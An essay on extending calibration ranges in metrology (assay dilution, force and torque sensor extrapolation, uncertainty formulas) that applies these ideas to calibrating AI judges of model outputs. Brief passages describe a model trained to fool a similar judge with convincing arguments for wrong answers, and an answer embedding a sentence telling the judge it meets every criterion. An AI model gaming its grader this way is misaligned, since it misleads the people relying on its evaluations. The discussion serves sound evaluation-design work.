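When laboratories have no such law, they can often change the item to bring it within the calibrated range instead of extending the curve. Suppose an assay is calibrated for 1 to 500 nanograms of a drug per millilitre of blood plasma (ng/ml), and a patient's sample is above that range. The laboratory mixes one part of the sample with nine parts of drug-free plasma and measures the mixture. If the result is 120 ng/ml, the original concentration was ten times that, or 1,200 ng/ml.

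This replaces an assumption about the curve with the assumption that dilution reduces the concentration exactly tenfold and has no other effect on the reading. The laboratory can test the second assumption directly. Under ICH's guideline, it prepares samples with a known concentration above the range, dilutes them with plasma from the same species, and analyses at least five for each dilution factor. The mean must be within 15% of the true value, and the standard deviation may not exceed 15% of the mean. For a sample prepared at 2,000 ng/ml and diluted tenfold, the mean reading must be between 170 and 230 ng/ml.

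A laboratory may dilute a sample only if the dilution factor and the sample's concentration fall within the ranges it has validated. The test at 2,000 ng/ml covers the patient's sample at 1,200 ng/ml but not a sample at 4,000 ng/ml, even though a tenfold dilution would bring it to 400 ng/ml, well inside the calibration curve. According to FDA slides, the agency's assessors check whether the validated concentration covers the samples a laboratory diluted.

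The laboratory should also repeat the check in each run with diluted samples by including control samples diluted in the same way. If these controls fail, the laboratory rejects the results for the diluted samples but can keep the others. If many samples are above the range, ICH recommends changing the curve's range, if possible, and validating the change.

For ligand-binding assays, the laboratory tests at least three dilution factors and also analyses the concentrated control sample undiluted to check for the hook effect. Because of this effect, a sample at 50,000 ng/ml might read only 300 ng/ml undiluted. After a 200-fold dilution it reads 250 ng/ml, which multiplies back to 50,000 ng/ml. The laboratory can detect the error by comparing the two results, but not from the undiluted reading alone.

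Dilution does not help at the lower end of the range, where the laboratory can report only that the concentration is below the limit. At the upper end, the laboratory could similarly report "above 500 ng/ml", but Tata objects that this passes the problem back to the company that ordered the analysis, when the laboratory could have diluted the sample.

### Building a larger reference from several sensors

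A laboratory can divide a force among several sensors, although it cannot dilute one. Laboratories need such methods because machines that produce very large reference forces are difficult to build and extremely expensive. Medina's work was part of a European project to extend force calibrations beyond 15 meganewtons, up to 50.

In a build-up system, several smaller sensors stand side by side between two stiff plates. For the press at 2,000 kN, a laboratory could use three sensors, each calibrated up to 1,000 kN. It places the larger sensor above them in a testing machine, so that the whole force passes through the larger sensor and then divides among the three. If they show 650, 670 and 680 kN, the total is 2,000 kN, and the laboratory can add this reference value to the larger sensor's calibration. The load must be even enough to keep each of the three sensors within its own range.

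The uncertainty of the total depends on whether the three sensors share errors. If each has a standard uncertainty of 0.3 kN and the errors are independent, the standard uncertainty of the total is 0.52 kN. If all the error comes from the machine that calibrated them, it is 0.9 kN.

The method relies on the forces adding up, which is basic mechanics, but tilted sensors or bending plates can push part of the load sideways. The laboratory can check for this up to 1,500 kN, where the larger sensor is already calibrated, by comparing its reading with the sum of the other three. The plates bend more at 2,000 kN than at 1,500 kN, so the laboratory still has to extrapolate, but only a small correction for bending rather than the sensor's whole response.

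## How the uncertainty of an extrapolated reading is estimated

Some users cannot justify the cost of a build-up system for very large forces, so they extrapolate the curve of a single sensor instead. Tegtmeier, Wagner and Kumme (2015), in *Investigation of Transfer Standards in the Highest Range up to 50 MN*, describe this as the current approach for the largest forces in Europe, where no traceable calibration existed above 30 meganewtons (MN). They add that the risk of extrapolating could not be quantified, because nobody knew how sensors behave at such forces. Schäfer (2010), in *Examples and Proposed Solutions Regarding the Growing Importance of Calibration*, had reported the same worry among customers of the sensor manufacturer HBM.

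To estimate the uncertainty of an extrapolated reading, a laboratory has to allow for two kinds of error. Scatter in the calibration readings tilts the fitted curve slightly, and the resulting error grows the further the laboratory extends the curve. The curve may also have the wrong form, which is called model inadequacy. A standard formula gives the effect of scatter, but model inadequacy is much harder to estimate.

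### The formula for a straight line

Suppose a laboratory takes n readings at known values of x and fits a straight line to them by least squares. The readings scatter around the line with a standard deviation s. The standard uncertainty of the line at a point x₀ is then

u(x₀) = s × √[1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Sxx].

Here x̄ is the mean of the calibration points, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from x̄. The term 1/n comes from the uncertainty in the height of the line at x̄. The other term comes from the uncertainty in the slope and grows with distance from x̄.

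For calibration points at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the mean is 6 and Sxx is 16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16 = 40. If s is 0.1, u is 0.045 at the centre, 0.077 at x = 10 and 0.226 at x = 20. A single new reading at x = 20 also has a scatter of 0.1, which raises its uncertainty to 0.247.

The formula is the same beyond x = 10, where the calibrated range ends, and gives a value for any x₀, however far away. *Deliverable D3 within 19ENG08* (Weidinger, Song and colleagues, 2023) applies a weighted version to a torque sensor used in wind turbine test benches. The sensor has a range of 5 meganewton-metres (MN·m), but PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, could calibrate it only up to 1.1 MN·m. The formula gives an expanded uncertainty of 0.049% of the reading at 1.1 MN·m, 0.057% at 4 MN·m and 0.061% at 100 MN·m, which is 20 times the sensor's range and would presumably break it. The percentage levels off because,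 far from the calibration points, u and the reading both grow in proportion to the torque.

Even the estimated uncertainty at 1.1 MN·m looks too small, since the machine that supplied the reference torques has an expanded uncertainty of 0.08%. The calculation treats the errors at different torques as independent, so they partly cancel in the fit. An error in the machine would probably push many of the readings in the same direction, so it would not cancel.

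### Error from the wrong form of curve

The formula is correct if the true response is a straight line. Suppose the response also contains a small square term, 0.01x², which the laboratory does not know about. The straight line that best fits this term at the five calibration points is 0.12x − 0.28. The term is 0.08 above that line at x = 2 and x = 10, 0.04 below it at x = 4 and x = 8, and 0.08 below it at x = 6. These residuals are smaller than the scatter of 0.1, so with one reading at each point the laboratory would probably not notice a pattern.

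At x = 20, the square term is 4.00, but the line accounts for only 2.12 of it. The extrapolated value is therefore wrong by 1.88, about eight times the stated uncertainty of 0.226.

Calculating s from the residuals helps only a little. The hidden curvature would typically raise s from 0.1 to about 0.13 and u at x = 20 to 0.30, which is still less than a sixth of the error. If the laboratory took 100 readings at each point, u would fall to about 0.02 but the error would stay at 1.88, because the formula covers scatter but not error from fitting the wrong model. The bend would, however, then be visible in the averages.

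The laboratory can fit a parabola instead, which removes this error but makes the result much more sensitive to scatter. With the same points and the same s, u is then 0.094 at x = 10 and 1.28 at x = 20, because five scattered readings determine the curvature only loosely. With a cubic, u at x = 20 is 8.5. So the stated uncertainty at x = 20 can be 0.226, 1.28 or 8.5 for the same quality of data, depending on which terms the laboratory assumes to be zero.

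### Medina's comparison of partial ranges

Medina's six-step method estimates model inadequacy by calibrating the same sensor over several partial ranges. If the form of the curve is right, fitting it to any part of the range should give the same curve. The laboratory extends the fitted curves to full capacity, and the size of any disagreement between them gives a rough idea of how wrong the form is.

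1. The laboratory calibrates the sensor over several partial ranges.
2. It fits a polynomial of the same degree to each range. It divides each difference between a reading and the curve by its uncertainty, squares the results and adds them up. This sum, called chi-squared, may not exceed the number of points minus the number of fitted coefficients.
3. It picks one range as the reference and extends all the curves over the full range. It then calculates a similar sum for the differences between each curve and the reference curve, with a similar limit.
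4. It adds these sums together. The total may not exceed the number of curves it has compared with the reference.
5. It checks that the uncertainty of the extended curve is nowhere smaller than the uncertainty of the calibration itself.
6. If any condition fails, it adds a model-inadequacy term to the uncertainty of every point and raises the term until all the conditions hold. It may also drop a range that does not agree with the others.

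Medina tried this on the 2,000 kN force sensor whose 50% calibration was suspect, using ten forces in each of the four partial ranges, and checked the results against a calibration over the full range. The curve was V = a₁F + a₂F², where F is the force and V is the signal in millivolts per volt of supply (mV/V). It has no constant term because the laboratory subtracts the signal of the unloaded sensor.

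The table gives the relative standard uncertainty in use at 2,000 kN. Medina fitted the curve both from force to signal and from signal to force. The last column uses the published readings to compare the force-to-signal curve with the reading in the full-range calibration.

| Reference range | Force to signal | Signal to force | Actual error at 2,000 kN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (up to 1,500 kN) | 0.117% | 0.072% | Under 0.01% |
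| 30% (up to 600 kN) | 0.232% | 0.230% | 0.02% |
| 25% (up to 500 kN) | 0.463% | 0.563% | 0.09% |

Direct calibration at 2,000 kN has a relative standard uncertainty of 0.022%. The first row matches the case of the engineer with the press, whose sensor is calibrated up to 1,500 kN. If that sensor behaved like Medina's, its standard uncertainty at 2,000 kN would be between 1.4 and 2.3 kN, compared with about 0.4 kN after direct calibration.

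The straight-line formula nearly reproduces these figures. Dividing the curve by F gives V/F = a₁ + a₂F, which is a straight line. For ten equally spaced points up to 1,500 kN, the square root in the formula is 0.92 at 2,000 kN. Multiplying this by Medina's model-inadequacy term for the range, 0.123%, gives 0.113%. The remaining uncertainties of the sensor and the reference machine bring the total to 0.117%. In effect, Medina keeps the formula but replaces the scatter around one curve with a larger figure based on how much several curves disagree.

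The same calculation shows that short ranges do worse because 2,000 kN is further from the calibration points relative to their spread. This raises the square root from 0.92 for the 75% range to 3.1 for the 30% range and 3.8 for the 25% range. Medina attributes the worse results to a larger inadequacy term, but in the force-to-signal fits that term does not rise steadily as the range shortens. It is 0.123%, 0.072% and 0.118% for the same three ranges.

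All three uncertainties were at least five times the actual error, so they were conservative for this sensor. An uncertainty based only on scatter would have been too small for the 25% range. The straight-line formula, applied to that range's residuals, gives about 0.04% at 2,000 kN, less than half the actual error.

The estimate is also rough. For the 75% range, it is 0.117% in one direction and 0.072% in the other, although the sensor and readings are the same. In both cases, the condition in step 4 sets the size of the inadequacy term. The total in that condition comes from only two comparisons and reaches 1.98 in one case and 1.99 in the other, against a limit of 2. An estimate of spread from two comparisons could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

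### The calibration run that was 10% too high

The table leaves out the faulty 50% range. In the force-to-signal fits, the readings from that range fitted their own curve better than those from any other range, with a chi-squared of 0.0065 against a limit of 8. But they were too high by a nearly constant factor of 1.10. At 1,000 kN, for example, the sensor read 1.0442 mV/V in the 50% run and 0.9492 mV/V in the full-range run.

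The straight-line formula, applied to the scatter in this run alone, gives an uncertainty of less than 0.01% at 2,000 kN, but the extended curve is wrong by 10% at that force. The comparison with the 75% range revealed the error, because it gave a chi-squared of about 30,000, far above the same limit of 8.

When Medina used the 50% run as the reference anyway, the curves agreed only once the inadequacy term reached 22%, which gave a standard uncertainty of 40% at 2,000 kN. A reading that uncertain is useless as a measurement, but the uncertainty covers the error and is too large for any laboratory to overlook. Medina recommends trying every partial range as the reference, to avoid relying on one that disagrees with the rest.

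Medina does not explain what went wrong. A constant factor suggests a mistake of scale, such as a wrong amplifier setting, more than a change in how the metal deforms. The method could identify the faulty run because the other three agreed. With only the 50% and 75% runs, the laboratory would have known that one was wrong but not which. If the same mistake had affected all four partial runs, they would have agreed, and the result at 2,000 kN would have been 10% too high with a small stated uncertainty.

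### The case against stating an uncertainty

Sensor manufacturers have a practical interest in extrapolation because they sell sensors too large for their own laboratories to load to full capacity. In *Extending Transducer Calibration Range by Extrapolation*, a white paper from the American manufacturer Interface, Clegg argues that there is no practical way to derive an uncertainty for an extrapolated result. Glass (2022) announced the white paper in a post on the company's blog, *Extending the Calibration Range of a Transducer*, five years after Medina's work.

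Clegg still considers extrapolation useful when a full calibration costs too much, and compares three ways of doing it. In a worked example, a sensor that measures the strain in a loaded metal body reads 2.0225 at a load of 100, the end of its calibrated range. At a load of 200, a line through zero and the last point gives 4.0450, a line through the last two points gives 4.0491, and a parabola fitted to all six points gives 4.0536. Clegg prefers the parabola because sensors of this kind normally respond that way.

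Clegg's example contains enough information to calculate an uncertainty from scatter. The readings scatter around the parabola with a standard deviation of 0.00013, which gives a standard uncertainty of 0.0012 at a load of 200, or 0.03%. The difference between the parabola and the simplest line is about seven times that uncertainty. The scatter calculation does not allow for the parabola being wrong above 100.

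One could estimate the uncertainty by calibrating many sensors of the same model over both the limited and the full range, and checking how far off the extrapolated values were. Clegg rejects this as too expensive, because extrapolation is of most interest for large sensors, and both the sensors and the machines to load them are costly.

Clegg instead gives conditions under which a laboratory can be reasonably confident in the result. The highest stress in the sensor's body should be close to the strain gauges, and the body should be made from one piece, because joints can make the response depart from a parabola. Other sensors of the same model should have performed well in tests at full capacity. The laboratory should also mount the sensor carefully, because extrapolation magnifies errors in the calibration data.

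Clegg advises against any polynomial above degree two. Higher degrees almost always gave poorer extrapolations in Clegg's trials, consistent with the jump from 1.28 to 8.5 in the five-point example. The extrapolated load should also be a small multiple of the highest calibrated load. A multiple of five may be useful for some purposes, but about two is more reasonable for most. The multiple is only 1.33 for Medina's 75% range and four for the 25% range.

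Interface tested several force and torque sensors at limited and full range, and Clegg calls the agreement between the results "reasonably pleasing". The company did not select the sensors for this behaviour, but it already knew they were at least typically well behaved, so Clegg does not generalise the result to all sensors.

Medina and Clegg both extend a polynomial, usually the same one. They differ over whether agreement among a sensor's lower ranges is evidence about its response at higher loads. If a polynomial describes the full range, as Medina assumes, a disagreement measured below 1,500 kN also indicates the likely error at 2,000 kN. Clegg expects a well-designed sensor to follow a parabola but has no measure of how often, or how far, real sensors depart from it at high loads. If a joint began to slip at 1,700 kN, the reading at 2,000 kN would be wrong even if calibrations up to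 500, 600, 1,000 and 1,500 kN agreed perfectly.

Clegg's objection is right for a type of sensor that nobody has tested at full load. For such a sensor, Medina's uncertainty of 0.117% assumes that nothing new happens above 1,500 kN, and a laboratory that reports the figure should state that assumption. For a familiar type of sensor, full-load tests can provide evidence that the assumption usually holds.

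### Full-load tests of other sensors

The European project to which Medina contributed began to collect such evidence. Tegtmeier and colleagues describe a database of full and partial calibrations for several types of sensor, and they used it to compare four methods of extrapolation. The first extends a polynomial of degree one, two or three. The second does the same but leaves out the lowest forces, where most sensors are least linear. The other two extend a straight line from the top of the calibrated range, using the polynomial's slope at that point. One of these includes the lowest forces and the other leaves them out.

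No method was best for all sensors, and even a straight line fitted to all the data worked best for some, which counts against always preferring the parabola. Tegtmeier and colleagues suggest a trial at forces the laboratory can still reach. The laboratory extrapolates from a calibration up to 30% of capacity to 50%, compares each method's results with an actual calibration up to 50%, and uses the method that comes closest. On Medina's sensor, every method would have missed the 50% readings by about 10%, so the trial would also have revealed the faulty run.

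They also propose deriving uncertainties statistically from the database. This resembles the population test that Clegg considers too expensive, but several national institutes may be able to afford it if they share the cost.

Hegazy, Mohammad and Mohamed (2022), in *Extrapolation errors of force transducer curve fitting equations*, tested three small sensors with capacities of 200, 500 and 1,000 newtons. They fitted a cubic to readings from 5 to 50% of capacity and used it to predict the readings from 55 to 100%. The largest errors for the three sensors were 0.04%, 0.04% and 0.10% respectively. The third sensor's error peaked at 70% of capacity and was only 0.02% at full load. An error from the wrong form of curve would normally grow with distance from the fitted range, so this looks more like variation between calibration runs. That fits their conclusion that the extrapolation errors were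 about as large as the sensors' reproducibility errors, which are the differences between readings when the laboratory turns the sensor to a new position. Despite Clegg's advice, the cubic caused no obvious problem, perhaps because they extrapolated to only twice the highest fitted load.

Hegazy and colleagues encourage laboratories to extrapolate from partial calibrations but want tests on more types and sizes of sensor first. Size is a particular concern because Tegtmeier and colleagues found that some assumptions based on sensors in the kilonewton range fail in the meganewton range. Large steel parts are harder to heat-treat and less uniform in material, and the plates that transmit the force matter more. In a 30 MN build-up system, the combined sensors deviated from their individual calibrations by about 0.15% with the original plates and about 0.01% with stiffer ones. That difference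 is larger than the whole uncertainty Medina calculated for extrapolating from 1,500 to 2,000 kN.

### Scaling up the uncertainty of a torque sensor

PTB could not check its 5 MN·m torque sensor at full load because no machine could calibrate it above 1.1 MN·m. *Traceable Torque Measurement under Rotation in Nacelle Test Benches* (Weidinger and Foyer, 2019) reports that this limit led to an extrapolation method that includes an uncertainty for the prediction itself.

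The later report by Weidinger and colleagues describes a simple version, in which the laboratory multiplies the relative uncertainty at the highest calibrated torque by the ratio of the extrapolated torque to that torque. At 5 MN·m the ratio is about 4.5, and the expanded uncertainty rises from roughly 0.08% to 0.38%. Two variants add allowances based on the sensor's accuracy class and give 0.40% and 0.53%. The straight-line formula gives less than 0.06% for the same sensor at the same torque.

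The multiplication has a rough justification, although the report does not derive it from a theory of the sensor. If the relative uncertainty grows in proportion to the torque, the absolute uncertainty grows with the square of the torque, as does the error from neglecting a square term. The rule therefore allows for undetected curvature in the sensor's response whose effect at 1.1 MN·m is as large as the calibration uncertainty there.

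Weidinger and colleagues support using a straight line on the basis of two tests. For a 20 kN·m sensor, they compared calibrations up to 20, 50 and 80% of capacity with one over the full range, and the slopes differed by less than the calibration uncertainty. The 5 MN·m sensor also gave consistent slopes in four partial ranges, but the highest range ended at 22% of capacity. They say that the method does not replace calibration and that laboratories should use it only when calibration is impossible.

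In 2023 PTB was about to start operating a 5 MN·m calibration machine with an expected expanded uncertainty of less than 0.5%. The machine makes it possible to check extrapolated readings directly, but if its uncertainty is close to 0.5%, the check can detect only errors larger than those the scaling rule already allows for.

Medina's data allow a stricter test of the rule. At 2,000 kN, the rule would give standard uncertainties of about 0.03% from the 75% range (the actual error was under 0.01%), 0.07% from the 30% range (actual error 0.02%) and 0.08% from the 25% range (actual error 0.09%). It does well on these three and gives smaller uncertainties than Medina's method. However, it would give 0.05% from the 50% run, where the result was wrong by 10%.

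## What a calibrated range would mean for an AI judge

The methods for extrapolating a force all depend on how far 2,000 kN is from the calibration points. A force sensor has one obvious axis, with an order and a unit, but a set of expert-labelled answers does not, so a team with an AI judge must choose an axis before it can measure such a distance. The team could use the judge's own score, the difficulty of the task, the capability of the judged model, the subject domain or the form of the answer.

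### The judge's own score

A judge can give very different answers the same score, so a score within the calibrated range doesn't show that a new answer resembles the ones used in calibration. A team could still choose to define the range by score, because the judge scores every output and scores have an order. If the calibration answers scored between 3 and 9, any new answer scoring in that interval would count as inside the range. An engineer can make a similar check by reading on a display that a load is below 1,500 kN, but that works because, under fixed conditions, each force gives a different sensor signal.

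Suppose experts have labelled 100 answers, 80 good and 20 bad, and the judge gave an 8 to 60 of the good ones and 3 of the bad ones. An answer with an 8 is then good 95% of the time. A newer model also gives 80 good answers in 100, but its bad ones are fluent, with the mistake hidden in a single step. If the judge still gives an 8 to 60 of the good answers but now also to 12 of the bad ones, an answer with an 8 is good only 83% of the time. Users can't detect this change from the score alone. The hook effect causes the same problem in drug assays, where a sample far above the range can give a reading inside it.

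The problem is worse for a judge that only passes or fails answers. Both verdicts will have occurred during calibration, so no verdict can fall outside the range. Scores are still useful as a warning. If no calibration answer scored 10 but many of the new model's answers do, the team knows something has changed.

### Task difficulty and model capability

A simple measure of a task's difficulty is the share of models that fail it, but this depends on which models tried. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, separates the two. In a common version, the probability that a model with ability θ solves a task with difficulty b is

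P = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)]),

where a describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model solves 50% of tasks at its own level, 73% of tasks one unit below it and 88% of tasks two units below it. A researcher records which models solved which tasks, fits the formula to the results, and gets a position for every model and every task on the same scale.

This is the closest a judge comes to having a force axis, because the scale has an order and a new model can be clearly above the strongest calibrated one. But the results have to come from a trustworthy source. If the judge itself decided which answers were correct, its errors would also affect the ability estimates, and the team would be using the judge to check whether the judge is in range.

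This scale also measures how hard a task is to solve, whereas a judge has to check the answer. Suppose half of all models fail to find the prime factors of a certain large number, and half fail to prove a certain theorem. Checking the factors takes one multiplication, but checking the proof means following every step. If the team calibrated its judge only on factoring tasks, the proof would fall within the calibrated range of difficulty even though the calibration included nothing like it.

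A model can detect some errors and miss others even within one task. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, gave the free version of ChatGPT an organic chemistry exercise with a different planted error in each of five conversations. When asked neutrally to evaluate the results, it detected three of the errors but missed one in the amount of oxidant and one in the scale of the experiment. Five conversations are too few to estimate an error rate. But the exercise was essentially the same each time, so its difficulty does not explain which errors the model missed.

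Capability is the axis that best matches the team's worry about newer and stronger models, but two models with the same ability can make different mistakes. Suppose two models both have an ability of 1.5. One makes careless slips. The other, which its developer trained to earn high grades from a similar judge, gives convincing arguments for its wrong answers. If the team calibrated its judge on the first model, the second may still mislead the judge, even though its ability is exactly at a calibration point.

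Interpolation is doubtful for the same reason. A force of 1,000 kN is between 900 and 1,050 kN in the only respect that affects the sensor's reading, but a model of intermediate ability won't necessarily make intermediate mistakes. Only tests on new models can show how much this matters in practice.

### Subject domain and form of the answer

Domains have no order, so a team cannot interpolate between law and chemistry and can only list the domains it has covered. The list matters because the same judge can behave very differently in two domains. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human scores with those of two AI judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on conversations between customers and automated voice agents in retail and telecoms. The table shows two of the paper's measures for GPT-4.1 when the agents had no background information about the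 customer. The judge's scores are calculated from the published ratios.

| Measure | Domain | Human score | GPT-4.1 score | Human score divided by judge's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action safety | Retail | 0.667 | 0.47 | 1.42 |
| Irreversible action safety | Telecoms | 0.978 | 0.18 | 5.50 |
| Turn efficiency | Retail | 0.831 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Turn efficiency | Telecoms | 0.817 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

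On safety, humans scored telecoms higher than retail, but the judge scored retail higher. A team that calibrated the judge on retail would multiply the judge's telecoms score by 1.42 and get 0.25, whereas the human score was 0.978. On turn efficiency, the retail calibration would have worked almost perfectly for telecoms. A judge can therefore have a different calibrated range for each measurand, even on the same conversations.

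The name of a domain can also hide gaps in coverage. The 122 telecoms conversations were all about picture messages, service outages or mobile data. A billing dispute would also count as telecoms but be unlike any of them. Only one of the 120 retail conversations was about changing a payment method.

The form of an answer includes its length, layout and language, and whether it contains code. A program can measure most of this. But a 300-word answer within a calibrated range of 50 to 500 words may still be a table when all the calibration answers were prose, or include a sentence addressed to the judge with the claim that the answer meets every criterion.

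### Describing a population of outputs

The team has to record several axes, because no single one is enough. Scopes of accreditation do this too, as when an entry for flowmeters limits both flow and temperature. But a calibration can cover each axis and still miss some combinations. If all the long answers in the calibration came from weak models and all the short ones from strong models, the judge has not been tested on long answers from strong models.

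Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. Three models, four domains and three length bands make 36 combinations. At 50 answers per combination, experts would have to label 1,800 answers, and adding a second language would double that number.

The team can instead draw a random sample from a defined population, such as all the answers that three named models gave to customers in October. The sample will then include common combinations in roughly the right proportions, even ones the team did not think of. The calibration holds on average for that population, though not necessarily for rare kinds of answer within it, and it provides no evidence about a fourth model. An AI judge's calibrated range is therefore better described as a population than as an interval. An output is inside the range if it comes from that population and the team uses the judge under the same conditions as during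 calibration.

### Influence quantities and operating conditions

The conditions matter because influence quantities can change a grade even when the quality of the answer stays the same. These quantities can come from the measured system, the equipment or the environment, according to *influence quantity* (2001), an entry in Electropedia, an online dictionary of electrical terms.

In the third edition of the VIM, JCGM (2012) calls the limits within which an instrument performs as designed its rated operating conditions. For an AI judge, the prompt wording, model version and reasoning setting are part of the equipment, so the team can fix them. Answer length and style are properties of the output being judged, just as bilirubin, in one of the VIM's examples, is a pigment in a blood sample that can disturb a measurement of haemoglobin. The team cannot fix these properties, so it should state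 the range it has covered and check each new batch against it.

To measure how length affects the judge's grades, a team could have it grade a short answer and a padded version of the same answer. Experts should grade both versions too, because padding may make the answer itself worse, whereas heating a force sensor does not change the force being measured.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, estimate several such effects at once from ordinary outputs. For each output, their model assumes that

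judge's score = β × human score + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

The X's are features such as length or sentiment, and each γ is how far that feature shifts the judge relative to humans. For a pass or fail verdict, the scores are log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a pass divided by the probability of a fail. Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.3 for every extra 100 words. If humans are evenly split on an answer that is 200 words longer than average, the judge's log-odds are 0.6, so it passes the answer 65% of the time. Subtracting 0.6 from the log-odds brings the pass rate back to 50%.

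The correction is relative to human preferences because humans may also value some of these features, and removing a shared preference could make the judge agree with them less. Maia Polo and colleagues report better agreement with human ratings for six judges on two benchmarks. But the team has to choose the features in advance, and the correction can't remove the effect of a persuasive style unless someone has found a way to measure persuasiveness.

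**Prompt wording.** In Lavinda's pilot, the user followed the neutral request with a remark that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. The model then found both errors it had missed. The remark always came second, so the model may have improved because it looked at the data again, not because of the wording. It also raised speculative concerns about the version without a planted error, which suggests that a prompt hinting at mistakes could cause false alarms.

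Singh and colleagues also scored how well the agents avoided unnecessary requests for confirmation. As judges in one retail setup, GPT-4.1 gave about twice the human score and GPT-5 gave about half of it. A correction that made GPT-4.1 agree with the humans would have moved GPT-5's score further from theirs.

**Reasoning setting.** When a judge gives its grade without reasoning first, a researcher can read the exact probability of each grade from the model. When the judge reasons first, the probabilities depend on the reasoning it wrote in that run. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore run the judge several times and count how often each grade occurs. They say reasoning usually improves the judgments but makes them more expensive.

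If one of these settings has to change, the team needs to compare the old judge with the new one. *Harmonising ctDNA Measurement in Haematological Malignancies*, a review of blood tests for tumour DNA, recommends that a laboratory changing its method run the old and new methods on the same samples, with extra samples close to the threshold for a positive result. The laboratory then keeps the threshold, recalibrates it or applies a documented conversion. For a judge, the extra samples would be answers that only just pass or fail.

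### Commutability of the calibration set

A judge's calibration can also fail because the calibration items are unlike the outputs the team wants to grade. Clinical chemists have a similar problem with the reference materials they use to calibrate instruments. A reference material is commutable if the instrument responds to it as it does to a routine sample containing the same amount of the substance. *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification* (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025) examined three reference materials for metals in blood. The producers had burst the blood cells, added calcium and metals, and freeze-dried the result. If such processing changes an instrument's response, calibrating with the material biases every patient's result, even when the certified concentration is right.

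Linsinger and colleagues also describe a case outside medicine. A laboratory had used certain hard coals to calibrate its own method for measuring volatile matter in coal. On a certified sample of a different hard coal, its method gave a different result from the standard method.

To test commutability, laboratories measure routine samples and the reference material with two methods. If one method reads 4% higher than the other on patients' blood, it should also read about 4% higher on the reference material. Linsinger and colleagues used 42 blood samples and set a limit on the acceptable difference. The material was commutable in five of their 22 assessments and not commutable in one, and the other 16 were inconclusive.

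For an AI judge, the two methods are grading by experts and grading by the judge. A calibration set is commutable if the expert and judge grades are related in the same way on that set as on the outputs the team now wants to grade. Outputs from old models are natural samples, but a set of them can stop being commutable even if it stays the same, because the outputs to be graded change. IUPAC's *commutability of a reference material* (2021) advises laboratories to monitor the stability of their reference materials. A team with an AI judge also has to monitor the outputs it wants to grade.

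Artificial errors are attractive because natural ones can be scarce. If a strong model is wrong 2% of the time, experts have to read about 5,000 answers to find 100 bad ones. Planting a mistake in each of 100 good answers takes much less work. Virologists face a similar shortage. According to *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices*, producers of cytomegalovirus calibrators grow the virus in tissue culture because they cannot get enough material from patients. Studies of the commercial calibrators found them commutable for some pairs of laboratory methods but not for others. A set of planted errors that suits one AI judge may likewise not suit another.

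A judge may find planted errors more easily than natural ones. A changed number often contradicts the nearby text, which was written around the correct value, whereas a model that makes its own mistake usually carries it through to the conclusion. Suppose a judge catches 90% of planted errors but only 60% of natural ones, and never marks a good answer as bad. A new model gives 200 bad answers in 1,000, and the judge catches 120 of them. A team that relies on the 90% rate would estimate 120/0.9, or about 133 bad answers, instead of 200. The review of tumour DNA tests similarly warns that non-commutable reference materials can lead to over-optimistic claims about performance.

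The team can check this by having experts find some natural errors in the new model's output. If the judge catches 60% of 50 such errors, the expanded uncertainty is about 14 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish the result from a 90% catch rate on planted errors, but a 70% rate on planted errors would leave the comparison inconclusive.

Linsinger and colleagues also criticise an older test that accepts a reference material if its results fall within the scatter of the patients' results. When that scatter is large, almost any material passes. The same test would be too lenient for an AI judge that agrees only loosely with experts.

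### Whether "correct" is a measurement result

The third edition of the VIM excludes nominal properties from measurement. Unlike quantities, these properties, such as the colour of a paint sample or a two-letter country code, have no magnitude. Some verdicts are nominal too. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, "Canberra" is correct and "Sydney" is incorrect, and neither verdict is an amount of anything. But if a judge uses a rubric to decide whether a summary is clear enough, a pass means that the summary's clarity is above some level. Summaries can be ordered by clarity, so clarity can be an ordinal quantity, which the VIM treats as measurable.

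Whether a property counts as a quantity depends partly on how one describes it. An annotation in JCGM's *[VIM3] 1.30 nominal property* notes that a pure colour can also be described by its wavelength, which is a quantity. Similarly, a team could count the factual errors in an answer instead of calling it correct or incorrect.

A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" on one answer is nominal, so it cannot have a "plus or minus" uncertainty, but the team can give the probability that it is wrong. The team also cannot interpolate between verdicts, since there is no value between "correct" and "incorrect". The share of correct answers, however, is a quantity, so a range statement for a judge should give an uncertainty for the share and error rates for the verdicts used to calculate it.

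The draft fourth edition of the VIM, from ISO/IEC, has a separate chapter for nominal properties. It uses "examine" instead of "measure" for these properties, and the chapter has entries for the uncertainty, calibration and traceability of examinations. In these terms, an AI judge would examine each answer, and the team would measure the share that is correct. According to JCGM minutes, a workshop in November 2025 concluded that uncertainty is relevant to classification and examination by AI systems.

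### An example of a range statement

The company, the models and all the figures in the following example statement are invented. Uncertainties are expanded, with a coverage factor of two, and given in percentage points.

| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Judge | Model J, version of 1 September 2026, with prompt and rubric version 7 |
| Measurand | Share of a model's answers that experts would pass under rubric version 7 |
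| Reference labels | Two trained support agents graded each answer without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 91% of answers. |
| Judged models | A, B and C, with 400 answers from each |
| Population | Random sample of answers to customers of one phone company, October 2026 |
| Domains | Billing, faults and changes of contract |
| Form of the answers | English prose of 40 to 350 words |
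| Operating conditions | Medium reasoning setting, one run per answer, no reference answer in the prompt |
| Good answers that the judge passes | 92% ± 2 (828 of 900) |
| Bad answers that the judge fails, model A | 86% ± 6 (120 of 140) |
| Bad answers that the judge fails, model B | 79% ± 8 (75 of 95) |
| Bad answers that the judge fails, model C | 60% ± 12 (39 of 65) |
| Sources of uncertainty included | Random sampling of answers only, not mistakes by the experts |
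| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or any earlier change to the judge, the prompt, the rubric or the judged models |
| Not covered | Other models, including later versions of A, B and C; other companies, domains and languages; tables and code; any model trained on this judge's grades |

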